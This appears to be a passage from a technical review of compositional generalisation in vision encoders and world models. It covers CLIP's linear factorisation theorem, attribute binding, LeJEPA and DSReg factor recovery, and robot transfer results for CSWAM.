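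The main example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and contrastive training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors, called embeddings. To classify a picture, a user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the most similar one. Each phrase's score is the dot product of its embedding with the picture's, so the phrase acts as a linear classifier. SigLIP, from Google, is similar but computes its loss separately for each picture-caption pair. DINO, from Meta, learns from pictures alone.

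Even a huge training set contains few of the possible combinations. Pictures of a cat on a person are common and pictures of a person on a cat are rare, but "a photo of a person" should match both.

### Three requirements

Uselis and colleagues describe a picture by $k$ factors, each with a fixed list of values. They keep the encoder fixed and train a linear classifier for each factor on some of the combinations. Such a system should meet three requirements:

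- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some region of the embedding space makes the classifiers output exactly those values.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted training set name every factor correctly in every combination.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted training sets give every picture the same probabilities.

The main result covers factors with two values each. It allows two rules for choosing the training set. One permits any set of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half of the total. The other permits any combination together with the $k$ combinations that differ from it in one factor. If classifiers trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss meet all three requirements, the embedding of a combination $c$ must satisfy

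$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) \ \text{ for } i \neq j .$$

In words, the embedding is a sum of one vector per factor, and changes in different factors move it in perpendicular directions. The first property, linear factorisation, is a form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in space. Evidence for this hypothesis had mostly been observational, such as analogies by vector addition. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023), for example, averaged the embeddings of longer phrases to get vectors called "ideal words", and found that sums of these vectors often approximate the text embeddings of models like CLIP well.

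Conversely, if the factors have two values and the embeddings have both properties, classifiers trained under either rule will transfer and be stable.

### Eight combinations from four training points

Suppose a ball is red or blue, small or large, and on the left or right of the ramp. Let the small red ball on the left have the embedding $(0,0,0)$. Making it blue adds $(1,2,2)$, making it large adds $(2,1,-2)$ and moving it to the right adds $(2,-2,1)$. The three added vectors all have length 3, and the dot product of any two is zero.

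| Ball | Embedding | In training? |
|---|---|---|
| Small, red, left | $(0,0,0)$ | Yes |
| Small, blue, left | $(1,2,2)$ | Yes |
| Large, red, left | $(2,1,-2)$ | Yes |
| Small, red, right | $(2,-2,1)$ | Yes |
| Large, blue, left | $(3,3,0)$ | No |
| Small, blue, right | $(3,0,3)$ | No |
| Large, red, right | $(4,-1,-1)$ | No |
| Large, blue, right | $(5,1,1)$ | No |

The colour classifier has to separate one blue ball from three red ones. The boundary with the widest margin gives the score

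$$\tfrac{2}{9}(z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3) - 1,$$

which is 1 for the blue training ball and $-1$ for the red ones. For the large blue ball on the right, which training never included, the score is $\tfrac29 (5+2+2) - 1 = 1$, exactly as for the familiar blue ball. The classifiers for size and position work the same way, so four training points are enough for all eight combinations. Starting from any other ball and its three neighbours would give the same classifiers.

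Representing each combination as a sum of factor vectors does not guarantee that a classifier will handle new combinations. Suppose a small red ball sits at the origin, blue adds $(1,0)$ and large adds $(0.6,0.8)$, so the two directions are 53 degrees apart. If the training set contains small red, small blue and large blue balls, the widest-margin linear classifier for blue has the score $2z_1 - 1$, where a positive score means blue. It gives the large red ball a score of 0.2 and wrongly labels it blue. If the training set instead contains small red, small blue and large red balls, the score is $2z_1 - 1.5z_2 - 1$, which classifies all four combinations correctly. When the directions are not perpendicular, success can therefore depend on which combinations are in the training set.

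### Why the geometry follows

The proof relies on the known result that, when a linear classifier can separate two classes, gradient descent moves its boundary towards the one with the widest margin. Uselis and colleagues scale this limiting classifier so that the nearest points on either side score 1 and $-1$. They work through the proof for the smaller training sets.

In such a set, only one point has the less common value of any given factor. That point must be the nearest to the boundary on its side, so its score is exactly 1 or $-1$. Every combination is that point in some permitted set, and stability means that all the sets give the same classifiers. So every combination scores exactly 1 or $-1$ for each factor, whatever the values of its other factors.

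The colour classifier's direction follows the shortest line from the lone blue ball to any red ball or weighted average of red balls. Uselis and colleagues compare this training set with the one built around the blue ball and show that the line must end at the red ball that differs only in colour. If it ended at an average of balls of different sizes, the size score there would lie strictly between $-1$ and 1, which the equations for the two training sets rule out. Changing the colour therefore adds the same vector whatever the other factors are, which gives the sum. Changing the size leaves the colour score unchanged, so the size vector must be perpendicular to the colour vector.

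The "requires" in the paper's title thus holds only for a model that succeeds with every permitted training set and always arrives at identical probabilities. Without this stability the conclusion fails, because an embedding can move within its region without crossing a boundary. Uselis and colleagues construct codes from which linear classifiers read every value perfectly, although sums of vectors explain as little as 32 per cent of the variation. The theorem also keeps the encoder fixed while the training set changes, whereas developers train an encoder like CLIP once, on one collection. It covers networks with a nonlinear classifier only if everything before the last linear layer counts as part of the encoder. The theorem describes what very reliable transfer would look like, but it would be too strong to say that every useful encoder must have this geometry.

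### How many dimensions the embedding needs

Divisibility alone implies that an embedding needs at least as many dimensions as there are factors, so $d \geq k$. With two values per factor, each classifier cuts the space with one flat boundary, and $k$ boundaries divide a $d$-dimensional space into at most

$$\sum_{r=0}^{d} \binom{k}{r}$$

regions. This is less than $2^k$ whenever $d < k$. Three lines, for example, divide a plane into at most $1+3+3 = 7$ regions, one too few for the eight balls.

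The number of values per factor does not affect the bound, because many values can lie along one line. If size $c$ sits at position $c$, a classifier can give each candidate size $j$ the score $2jc - j^2$, which is highest when $j = c$. The smaller version of CLIP has 512 dimensions, so the bound allows hundreds of factors. A stricter requirement is that every correct value gets one fixed score and every wrong value gets another. This takes $1 + k(n-1)$ dimensions for $k$ factors with $n$ values each, or 991 for ten factors with 100 values each.

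### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

To see how close existing encoders come, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the overall mean from the embeddings, then averaged those of all pictures that share a value, such as all pictures of large objects. They added up the averages for each picture's values and calculated how much of the variation in the real embeddings these sums explain ($R^2$). Before this calculation, they kept only the part of the embedding that the factor classifiers use and rescaled it so that every direction had the same variance. Without rescaling, the $R^2$ in one constructed example was 0.99 even though the code contained nothing about one of the two factors. Rescaling lowered it to 0.56.

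The trained encoders had an $R^2$ between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained one, so linear factorisation is only partial. The constructed example is a reason to interpret these scores cautiously, since a score near 0.5 could mean that every factor is roughly half additive, or that some directions are fully additive and others not at all.

For the main test of generalisation, they trained linear classifiers on 10 per cent of the combinations and measured accuracy on others. They also used text phrases as classifiers where the factors were easy to name.

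| Pictures | Number of factors | Classifiers | Relation between $R^2$ and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, simple shapes | 6 | Trained | Positive, but flatter near perfect accuracy |
| MPI3D, objects on a robot arm | 7 | Trained | Positive, but flatter near perfect accuracy |
| PUG-Animal, rendered animals | 4 | Trained, and text phrases | Positive with both |
| ImageNet-AO, adjective–noun pairs | 2 | Text phrases | Positive, measured on all pictures |

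On the first three sets, the relation held whether the classifiers trained on 0.1 per cent of the combinations or on 99.9 per cent. The relation flattens, which means that encoders can approach perfect average accuracy with only partial factorisation. The evidence is a correlation between models that differ in size, data and training method, so a generally better encoder might simply score higher on both measures.

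*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) fine-tuned several encoders, including CLIP and DINO, on pictures in which each shape appeared in only two colours, and located separate linear subspaces of their representations for shape and colour. The more reliably interventions on these subspaces had the intended effect, the better the encoders handled new pairs of shape and colour.

Directions for different factors were also close to perpendicular. Their average absolute cosine was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for directions belonging to the same factor. Low cosines are easy to get in a large space, since two random directions in 512 dimensions average about 0.04. The untrained encoder's average of 0.32 is a more informative comparison.

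CLIP and SigLIP were trained by contrasting images and captions, without a causal model, labelled interventions or a penalty that favours separate factors. Partial factor structure can therefore arise without causal representation learning. Captions often name factors, which might explain some of this structure, but DINO was trained without captions and had similar scores.

### Additive codes and disentangled codes

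The code for the eight balls is not disentangled, because making a ball blue changes all three coordinates. Rotating the code would put each factor on its own axis. More generally, if a code is exactly additive and changes in different factors are perpendicular, some rotation gives each factor its own group of coordinates. But a contrastive loss based on dot products is the same for every rotation of the code.

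When a factor has more than two values, linear factorisation is also weaker than recovering the factors up to a linear map. The vectors for small, medium and large need not lie on a line or be equally spaced. In OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, the vectors for size were nearly on a line, while those for orientation formed a curve in two dimensions. Vector arithmetic can still turn a small object's embedding into a large one's, but adding the difference between small and medium to a medium object's embedding may not produce a large one's.

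Neither linear factorisation nor disentanglement says anything about causes. The embeddings are the same sums whether larger balls roll further or not.

### Which colour belongs to which object

When a picture contains several objects, a purely additive code also cannot represent which colour belongs to which object. A red cube and a blue sphere give the same sum as a blue cube and a red sphere, because the four terms are the same.

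CLIP behaves much like this when it compares pictures with captions. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether CLIP could tell a correct caption from one with the attributes swapped. It chose correctly 50 to 56 per cent of the time on three sets of rendered scenes, where chance is 50. Yet linear classifiers trained on the picture embeddings alone identified the attribute of a given object with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy.

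Both encoders stored information about which attribute belonged to which object, but they stored it differently. Koishigarina and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and trained a single linear map on the text embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 58 to 95 per cent on CLEVR test scenes and from 62 to 74 per cent on the swapped captions of SugarCrepe, a benchmark based on photographs. As with training on contrasting relations, the choice of wrong answers made a large difference.

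In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) examined what CLIP's embeddings contain beyond sums of factors. For pictures with two objects, a sum of two object vectors explained up to 84 per cent of the variation in the embeddings, and a sum of single-factor vectors explained up to 71 per cent. When they subtracted the single-factor vectors, classifiers could hardly recognise colours or shapes separately, but still recognised whole objects with 85 per cent accuracy.

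However, CLIP does not seem to build these object vectors by a simple rule that extends to new objects. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's image embeddings from lists of factor values. For scenes made of unseen objects, the predicted embeddings usually gave the right individual factors, but classifiers identified the right objects from them in at most 20 per cent of cases.

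Contrastive training can avoid this limit. Transformers trained from scratch on symbolic descriptions of scenes learned to recognise unseen objects almost perfectly once training covered enough of the possible objects. Training had to cover about half of the objects when there were 400 possible, and 30 to 40 per cent when there were 125,000. A formula that included products of factor vectors fitted the transformers' embeddings much better than one with only sums.

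Multiplying colour and shape vectors can record which colour belongs to which object, information that is lost when all the vectors are added. Let red be $(1,2)$, blue $(3,1)$, cube $(1,2)$ and sphere $(2,1)$. With coordinate-wise multiplication, a red cube and a blue sphere give $(1,4) + (6,1) = (7,5)$, while a blue cube and a red sphere give $(3,2) + (2,2) = (5,4)$. Adding all four vectors gives $(7,6)$ in both cases. This is consistent with the theorem on linear factorisation, which concerns naming the factors in a picture, not matching them to objects.

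### More data or more varied data

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) investigated what produces linear factorisation. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers from scratch to name two factors, such as an object's colour and shape, and varied which combinations appeared in training.

They first increased the number of pictures up to fourfold without adding combinations. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 per cent below accuracy on familiar ones. But each factor had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, so a network could read both labels from the colour alone, however many pictures it saw. This makes the result weaker evidence against the value of more pictures than it seems.

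Adding combinations worked much better. The networks seemed to go through three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | Factors readable from the features | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Structure of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 per cent | Less than 80 per cent | Chance | Tangled |
| 25 to 75 per cent | 100 per cent | 60 to 80 per cent | Partly additive |
| Above 75 per cent | 100 per cent | Above 90 per cent on most sets | $R^2$ above 0.8, nearly perpendicular |

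The figures for how readable the factors were come from classifiers that were also trained on the missing combinations. In the middle phase, the features therefore contained all the information about the factors, but not in a form that carried over reliably to new combinations. The accuracies are somewhat optimistic because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to choose the best point in training.

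They also proved that if an encoder has perfect linear factorisation, two combinations per value are enough to train a classifier that works on all the others, provided the vectors are sufficiently independent and the chosen combinations link all the values. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. A network that still has to learn the structure may need more than 75.

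Pretrained encoders handle new combinations only partly. When Uselis and colleagues estimated each value's vector from two combinations, the best encoder on each set of pictures named at least one factor correctly in over 90 per cent of new combinations, but none was perfect on all factors. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. Pretrained encoders always did better than networks trained from scratch, and they too improved when their classifiers were trained on more combinations.

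Even a very large web dataset may not supply this variety. In LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned pictures, most possible adjective-noun pairs never occur. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied CLIP's training data and found that CLIP needed a diverse set of visual domains, such as photographs and sketches, to handle new pairs of domain and object class. Even with that diversity, CLIP sometimes did worse on a new pair than on a domain that was missing from training.

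## World models: recovering single state variables and reusing them

Image encoders such as CLIP describe one picture at a time, but a robot also has to anticipate what happens next. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an action. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes between different things that share this name, including predictors, which specify what is likely to happen, representations, which turn observations into usable variables, and causal models, which specify mechanisms. Good predictions therefore do not show that a model's internal variables are the true factors of the scene, which this literature calls state variables.

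### Predicting codes instead of pixels

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict the code of a later frame rather than its pixels. One version, LeJEPA, trains an encoder to give consecutive frames similar codes. Giving every frame the same code would satisfy this objective, so a second term prevents this collapse by pushing the codes towards a Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates. InfoNCE prevents it with random candidates. LeJEPA doesn't use these, so it is closely related to contrastive learning but not an instance of it.

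Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, worked out what this training recovers when the $N$ factors are independent standard Gaussian variables that change according to

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. Let $h$ be the map from the true factors to the code. If the codes have the required Gaussian distribution, the training loss is

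$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2 = 2N - 2\sum_i \mathbb{E}[h_i(z')\,h_i(z)] ,$$

so the encoder has to make consecutive codes as strongly correlated as possible. With $\rho = 0.9$, a coordinate that is linear in the factors has a correlation of 0.9 between frames. A purely quadratic component has only $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and a cubic one 0.73. A coordinate with 80 per cent of its variance in a linear part and 20 per cent in a cubic part would reach 0.87. Any nonlinear distortion therefore raises the loss, and the best encoder recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection. The rotation remains undetermined, as it does with InfoNCE.

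The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Klindt and colleagues proved that, among worlds with independent factors and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. The theorem also assumes that each factor evolves independently of the others, which excludes even a moving ball whose next position depends on its velocity. There is therefore no causal graph between factors to recover. The theorem does not include actions, and *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) notes that existing results do not establish whether models that include actions recover both the state and its dynamics.

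### When a rotation matters

Klindt and colleagues also proved that planning with a rotated code leads to the same actions and cost as planning with the true factors, provided that rotating the state does not change the cost, as when the cost depends only on the state's distance from the origin. The result fails for a cost such as "move the cup but leave the knife where it is", unless the cost function is rotated to match.

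In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) give a more general test of whether a code is reusable, defined relative to a family of future tasks. The test has two requirements. First, the code must retain every distinction that the tasks need. If the tasks are to name a ball's colour and say whether it is large, the code can discard the ball's position, but it would be inadequate if a task about position were added. Second, the code must have a consistent format, so that one decoding rule works for every sample. If an encoder stores colour and then size for some pictures, and size and then colour for others, no single rule can decode them all, although someone who knew the order for each picture could.

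Meng and colleagues separated the two requirements by transforming the codes of a frozen encoder in reversible ways and training new decoders on the result. The reuse score stayed at 0.41 when all samples shared one transformation. It fell to 0.34 when the samples were divided among two transformations, to 0.18 with eight, and to 0.015 when each sample had its own. Undoing the transformations restored the original score, so the information had been in the codes throughout.

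A fixed rotation is a shared transformation, and Meng and colleagues proved that it does no harm if the later decoder is unrestricted. A linear decoder can also compensate for it, but the rotation matters if the decoder is allowed to read only one or two coordinates.

Their results also suggest that gains in reuse depend on the tasks and the amount of labelled data. When labelled examples were scarce, training an encoder to retain a chosen set of distinctions raised reuse by 0.17 on tasks that needed them. With full supervision, the gain was only 0.02, and the confidence interval included zero. On 3dshapes, with a different family of tasks, the same kind of training lowered reuse by 0.04, although every encoder had solved its original task perfectly.

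### How DSReg finds single factors

*DSReg* (dependency-sparsity regularisation) removes the rotation that LeJEPA leaves. It relies on which pixels each coordinate affects, because the distribution of the codes contains no information about the rotation. Yujia Zheng and colleagues define a factor's footprint as the set of pixels it affects in at least some scenes. Their main condition, structural diversity, is that no two factors have the same footprint.

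Suppose a cup's colour affects only pixel 1, while a lamp affects pixels 1 and 2. The matrix of partial derivatives, with pixels as rows and factors as columns, and its version after a 45-degree rotation of the code are

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ 0 & c \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} a+b & b-a \\ c & c \end{pmatrix}.$$

The true factors have three non-zero dependencies and the rotated code normally has four, so choosing the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers the cup and lamp factors. If $a$ and $b$ were equal in every scene, the entry $b-a$ would always be zero and both codes would have three dependencies. A second condition excludes this case by requiring that no fixed combination of the non-zero derivatives in a row cancels in every scene. This is plausible if the lamp's effect on a pixel varies with the colour of the cup.

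The general proof uses the same idea. A coordinate that mixes several factors affects every pixel in any of their footprints. One can match each mixed coordinate to one of its factors, using no factor twice, and replacing the coordinate with that factor never adds dependencies. If all footprints differ, making all these replacements removes at least one dependency. Each coordinate of the sparsest code is therefore a single factor, up to order and sign. Footprints may overlap, and one may even lie inside another, as the cup's does here. Earlier conditions of this kind ruled that out.

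The derivatives are unknown in practice, so Zheng and colleagues estimate them. They sample frames, find the frames with the most similar codes for each, and fit a linear regression from codes to pixels in each neighbourhood. They then choose the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is easier to optimise than the number of nonzero derivatives. The method needs no decoder or labels, and it works on an already trained encoder.

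They write that the real world might not produce factors with identical footprints, but a single moving ball seems to be a counterexample. Its colour, size and position each affect every pixel that the ball can reach. The practical version may still separate these factors, because it uses the size of each effect as well as its presence, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Recovery and downstream use

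The table compares LeJEPA codes before and after the DSReg rotation. The encoders learned from pixels. $R^2$ comes from a linear regression on the whole code, so the rotation cannot change it. The few-shot score uses a handful of labelled examples to choose one coordinate for each factor and fit a straight line that predicts the factor from that coordinate.

| Pictures | $R^2$, whole code | MCC before | MCC after | Few-shot $R^2$ before | Few-shot $R^2$ after |
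|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight coloured patches that vary in intensity | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.96 | −0.08 | 0.88 |
| Eight objects, each in its own lane | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.96 | −0.14 | 0.90 |
| 3dshapes, with Gaussian factors | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.92 | not reported | not reported |

A coordinate with a correlation of 0.63 can explain at most 40 per cent of a factor's variance, and the error from fitting a line to so few examples can outweigh that. The negative scores mean the readout did worse than always guessing the average.

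The first two data sets suit the method, because each factor has its own region of the picture by design. On these, DSReg nearly matched a rotation fitted with the true labels, while standard methods that use only the codes, such as principal component analysis, left the factors mixed. On 3dshapes, a rival criterion that used the same estimated derivatives reached an MCC of 0.76. Two disentangling autoencoders scored below 0.3, but Zheng and colleagues had not tuned them for these pictures, and a flexible regression on their codes still explained about three quarters of the variation in the factors.

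DSprites was much harder, with an MCC of 0.60, barely above the rival criterion's 0.57. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low score to the encoder, whose whole code explained only about 53 per cent of the variation in the factors. All the factors also act on the same small shape, so they affect nearly the same part of the image, which may have contributed.

For the control test, a planner learned from 64 recorded transitions in three simulated environments. It predicted the change in each coordinate from only two inputs and used these predictions to rank sequences of actions. DSReg lowered the error from 0.81 to 0.58 for moving between two rooms, from 1.45 to 1.10 for pushing a block and from 1.24 to 0.85 for sliding a puck with a robot arm. In the editing test, a program changed only the coordinate that differed most between a start frame and a goal frame, then retrieved the closest existing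 frame. The edit counted as a success if the intended factor reached its goal and the others stayed nearly fixed. DSReg did better in all three tasks.

However, the codes in these environments were the exact simulator state multiplied by a random rotation, so the tests show the value of undoing a rotation but don't address the difficulty of learning the state from pixels. The gains were smaller with encoders trained on the patches and lanes. Control error fell from 0.63 to 0.52, and the $R^2$ of predictions five steps ahead rose from 0.74 to 0.81. A monitor for physically implausible changes was already almost perfect without DSReg.

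The tests also favour separate coordinates by restricting what the later module can read. Dense linear readouts and ordinary retrieval worked equally well with both codes, as Meng and colleagues' theory predicts for a shared rotation. The restriction isn't arbitrary, since a module trained on 64 examples can't learn to use many inputs, but the benefit has been shown only for modules restricted in this way.

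Transfer to new situations remains almost untested. In one experiment, the training data had rare factor values or correlated pairs of factors, while the test data were balanced. DSReg still improved recovery in every setting. The experiment did not withhold any combinations or introduce new objects, and it measured recovery rather than success at a later task. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

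### A contrastive map on a frozen video generator

Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, freeze a diffusion model that can already generate videos, convert each frame into the model's internal code, and train only a small map from that code to new coordinates. They supervise the contrastive training with extra information such as time, gravity or the commands sent to a robot. The InfoNCE version uses frames with similar extra information as positive pairs. Two other versions use time-contrastive learning and a generalisation of it that accepts other kinds of extra variable.

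The guarantee of component-wise recovery covers only the last two, and only if the data satisfy the assumptions of the original theorems. Sandilya and colleagues state that it does not extend to the InfoNCE version. Where the guarantee holds, the new coordinates also preserve the causal graph over time, which shows which variables at one moment influence which variables at the next. This is an advantage over DSReg, whose factors never influence one another.

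Two of the three test systems come from *CausalVerse*, a benchmark that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) created because real videos lack known factors and earlier synthetic ones were very simple. It has about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 simulated scenes, covering people in rooms, physical processes, robots and traffic, with between 3 and more than 100 factors per scene. In their tests, existing CRL methods were still difficult to apply, particularly to complex images.

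Sandilya and colleagues used its falling objects and robot arms, and added a simulated two-legged robot called Microduck. Every method had to return the correct number of arrows, so the F1 score for the graph is the share of arrows that the method got right. The iVAE, an autoencoder from Khemakhem and colleagues, also uses extra information but has no contrastive loss.

| System | Method | MCC | $R^2$ | Graph F1 |
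|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling object | Time-contrastive | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Falling object | InfoNCE | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Falling object | iVAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm | Time-contrastive | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Robot arm | InfoNCE | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Robot arm | iVAE | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Microduck | Time-contrastive | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Microduck | InfoNCE | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
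| Microduck | iVAE | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The time-contrastive codes contain almost everything about the state but do not give each variable its own coordinate, despite the component-wise theorem. They also do no better overall than the iVAE, so the contrastive loss does not seem essential. The high $R^2$ for the falling object is surprising because half of its state variables are velocities, which a still frame does not show. The code may have picked up regularities of the simulation, such as the relation between speed and time since release.

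The perfect graph is less impressive than it looks, because Sandilya and colleagues gave every method the true number of causes of each variable and the arrows from each variable to its own next value. For the falling object, this supplied six of the nine arrows, and the method only had to pick one further cause out of five candidates for each of the three position variables. Getting all three wrong would still have given an F1 of 0.67. For the robot arm, 25 of the 32 arrows were given, so a score of 0.92 corresponds to finding about four of the remaining seven. They also used the known state variables to align the code before estimating the graph, so the result shows that the code retains the information needed to find the arrows, but not that its own coordinates are the causal variables.

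The intervention test is more informative. It used 100 pairs of simulations. Both simulations in a pair started from the same state, but Microduck received a new speed command in one and a command of zero in the other. The model predicted the direction of the response correctly but usually underestimated its size. One second after a forward command, it predicted an increase in speed of 0.028, while the increase in the simulator was 0.046. A model trained on the true state was generally closer to the simulator.

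None of this tests transfer, because although the trajectories were new, the commands stayed within the training range and the robot and its surroundings were the same. The codes keep the distinctions needed for tasks about the physical state, and a decoder that reads the whole code can use them. A decoder limited to single coordinates would have trouble, much as it would with LeJEPA before its rotation. It is still unknown whether the format stays consistent in a different scene. CausalVerse could help to answer this, since its room scenes can serve as separate training and test domains.

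### A robot in unfamiliar surroundings

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from a system that is not designed to recover factors. *CSWAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on FastWAM, a robot model that learns to predict future video and actions together but generates only the actions when deployed. FastWAM takes only the current frame as input, in an encoding designed for reconstructing pixels. CSWAM adds a short history of frames, encoded by V-JEPA 2.1, a frozen video encoder. During training, a new component also learns to predict the encoder's features for future frames.

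CSWAM stands for "causal semantic world action model". "Causal" here means that the part that chooses actions can attend to current and past frames but not future ones. Liu and colleagues do not specify a causal graph, mechanisms or interventions on factors, and they do not measure whether any factor has its own coordinate.

They tested both models on a real two-armed robot that had to sort toys into containers or fold a towel. Normal trials changed the surroundings, hard trials also changed the lighting and the table, and extreme trials replaced the objects and containers as well. The results table gives the percentage of successes in 20 trials.

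| Task and level | FastWAM | CSWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, normal | 65 | 100 |
| Sorting, hard | 25 | 95 |
| Sorting, extreme | 10 | 75 |
| Folding, normal | 60 | 100 |
| Folding, hard | 5 | 40 |
| Folding, extreme | 0 | 10 |

Average success rose from 27.5 to 70 per cent. Each cell had only twenty trials, but most of the differences are too large to be chance. Success also rose in simulation, from 10 to 45 per cent on 50 two-armed tasks, when the models were trained only in tidy scenes and tested in randomised ones. When training included both kinds of scene, FastWAM averaged 92 per cent and CSWAM 94.5, so the added components matter mainly when the test scenes differ from the training scenes.

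It is unclear which component produced the improvement. The models that scored 10 and 45 per cent were pretrained on robot recordings (FastWAM on 5,000 hours of them, and CSWAM started from FastWAM's weights). Without this pretraining, success in randomised scenes was 2 per cent for FastWAM and 9 per cent for CSWAM. Liu and colleagues also tested removing the history and replacing the video encoder with a single-frame encoder, but only in models trained on both kinds of scene. Each change lowered success by less than two percentage points in those models, which is little evidence of its effect in unfamiliar scenes.

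On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with seven kinds of shift, CSWAM scored 77 per cent, compared with 73 for the best competitor and 52 for FastWAM. It beat that best competitor by 86 per cent to 55 with new camera angles, but trailed it by 52 to 60 when the robot started in an unusual position. The paper is inconsistent about whether CSWAM had robot pretraining in this test, so the comparison may favour CSWAM.

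CSWAM counts as reuse because its V-JEPA encoder learned from video without any robot actions. CSWAM's success suggests that the encoder retains the distinctions needed for sorting and folding. The tests keep the task but change its appearance, so they also check whether the encoder's format is consistent enough for the same policy to use codes from an unfamiliar room. In the failed trials, the encoder may have lost information the robot needed or represented it in a form the policy could not use. Training a new action component on codes from the unfamiliar scenes, with the encoder still frozen, would help distinguish these explanations.

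Causal assumptions can also help under distribution shift when a method does not try to separate the factors. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, assume that the mechanism that produces the label stays the same, while the distribution of a hidden common cause may change. They keep a pretrained encoder fixed and train a classifier for the worst case among the distributions this assumption allows. On Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label reverses between training and test, their method was 76 per cent accurate and the standard methods about 10 per cent. On ordinary photographs and drawings, where the assumption holds only approximately, their method was competitive with existing ones.
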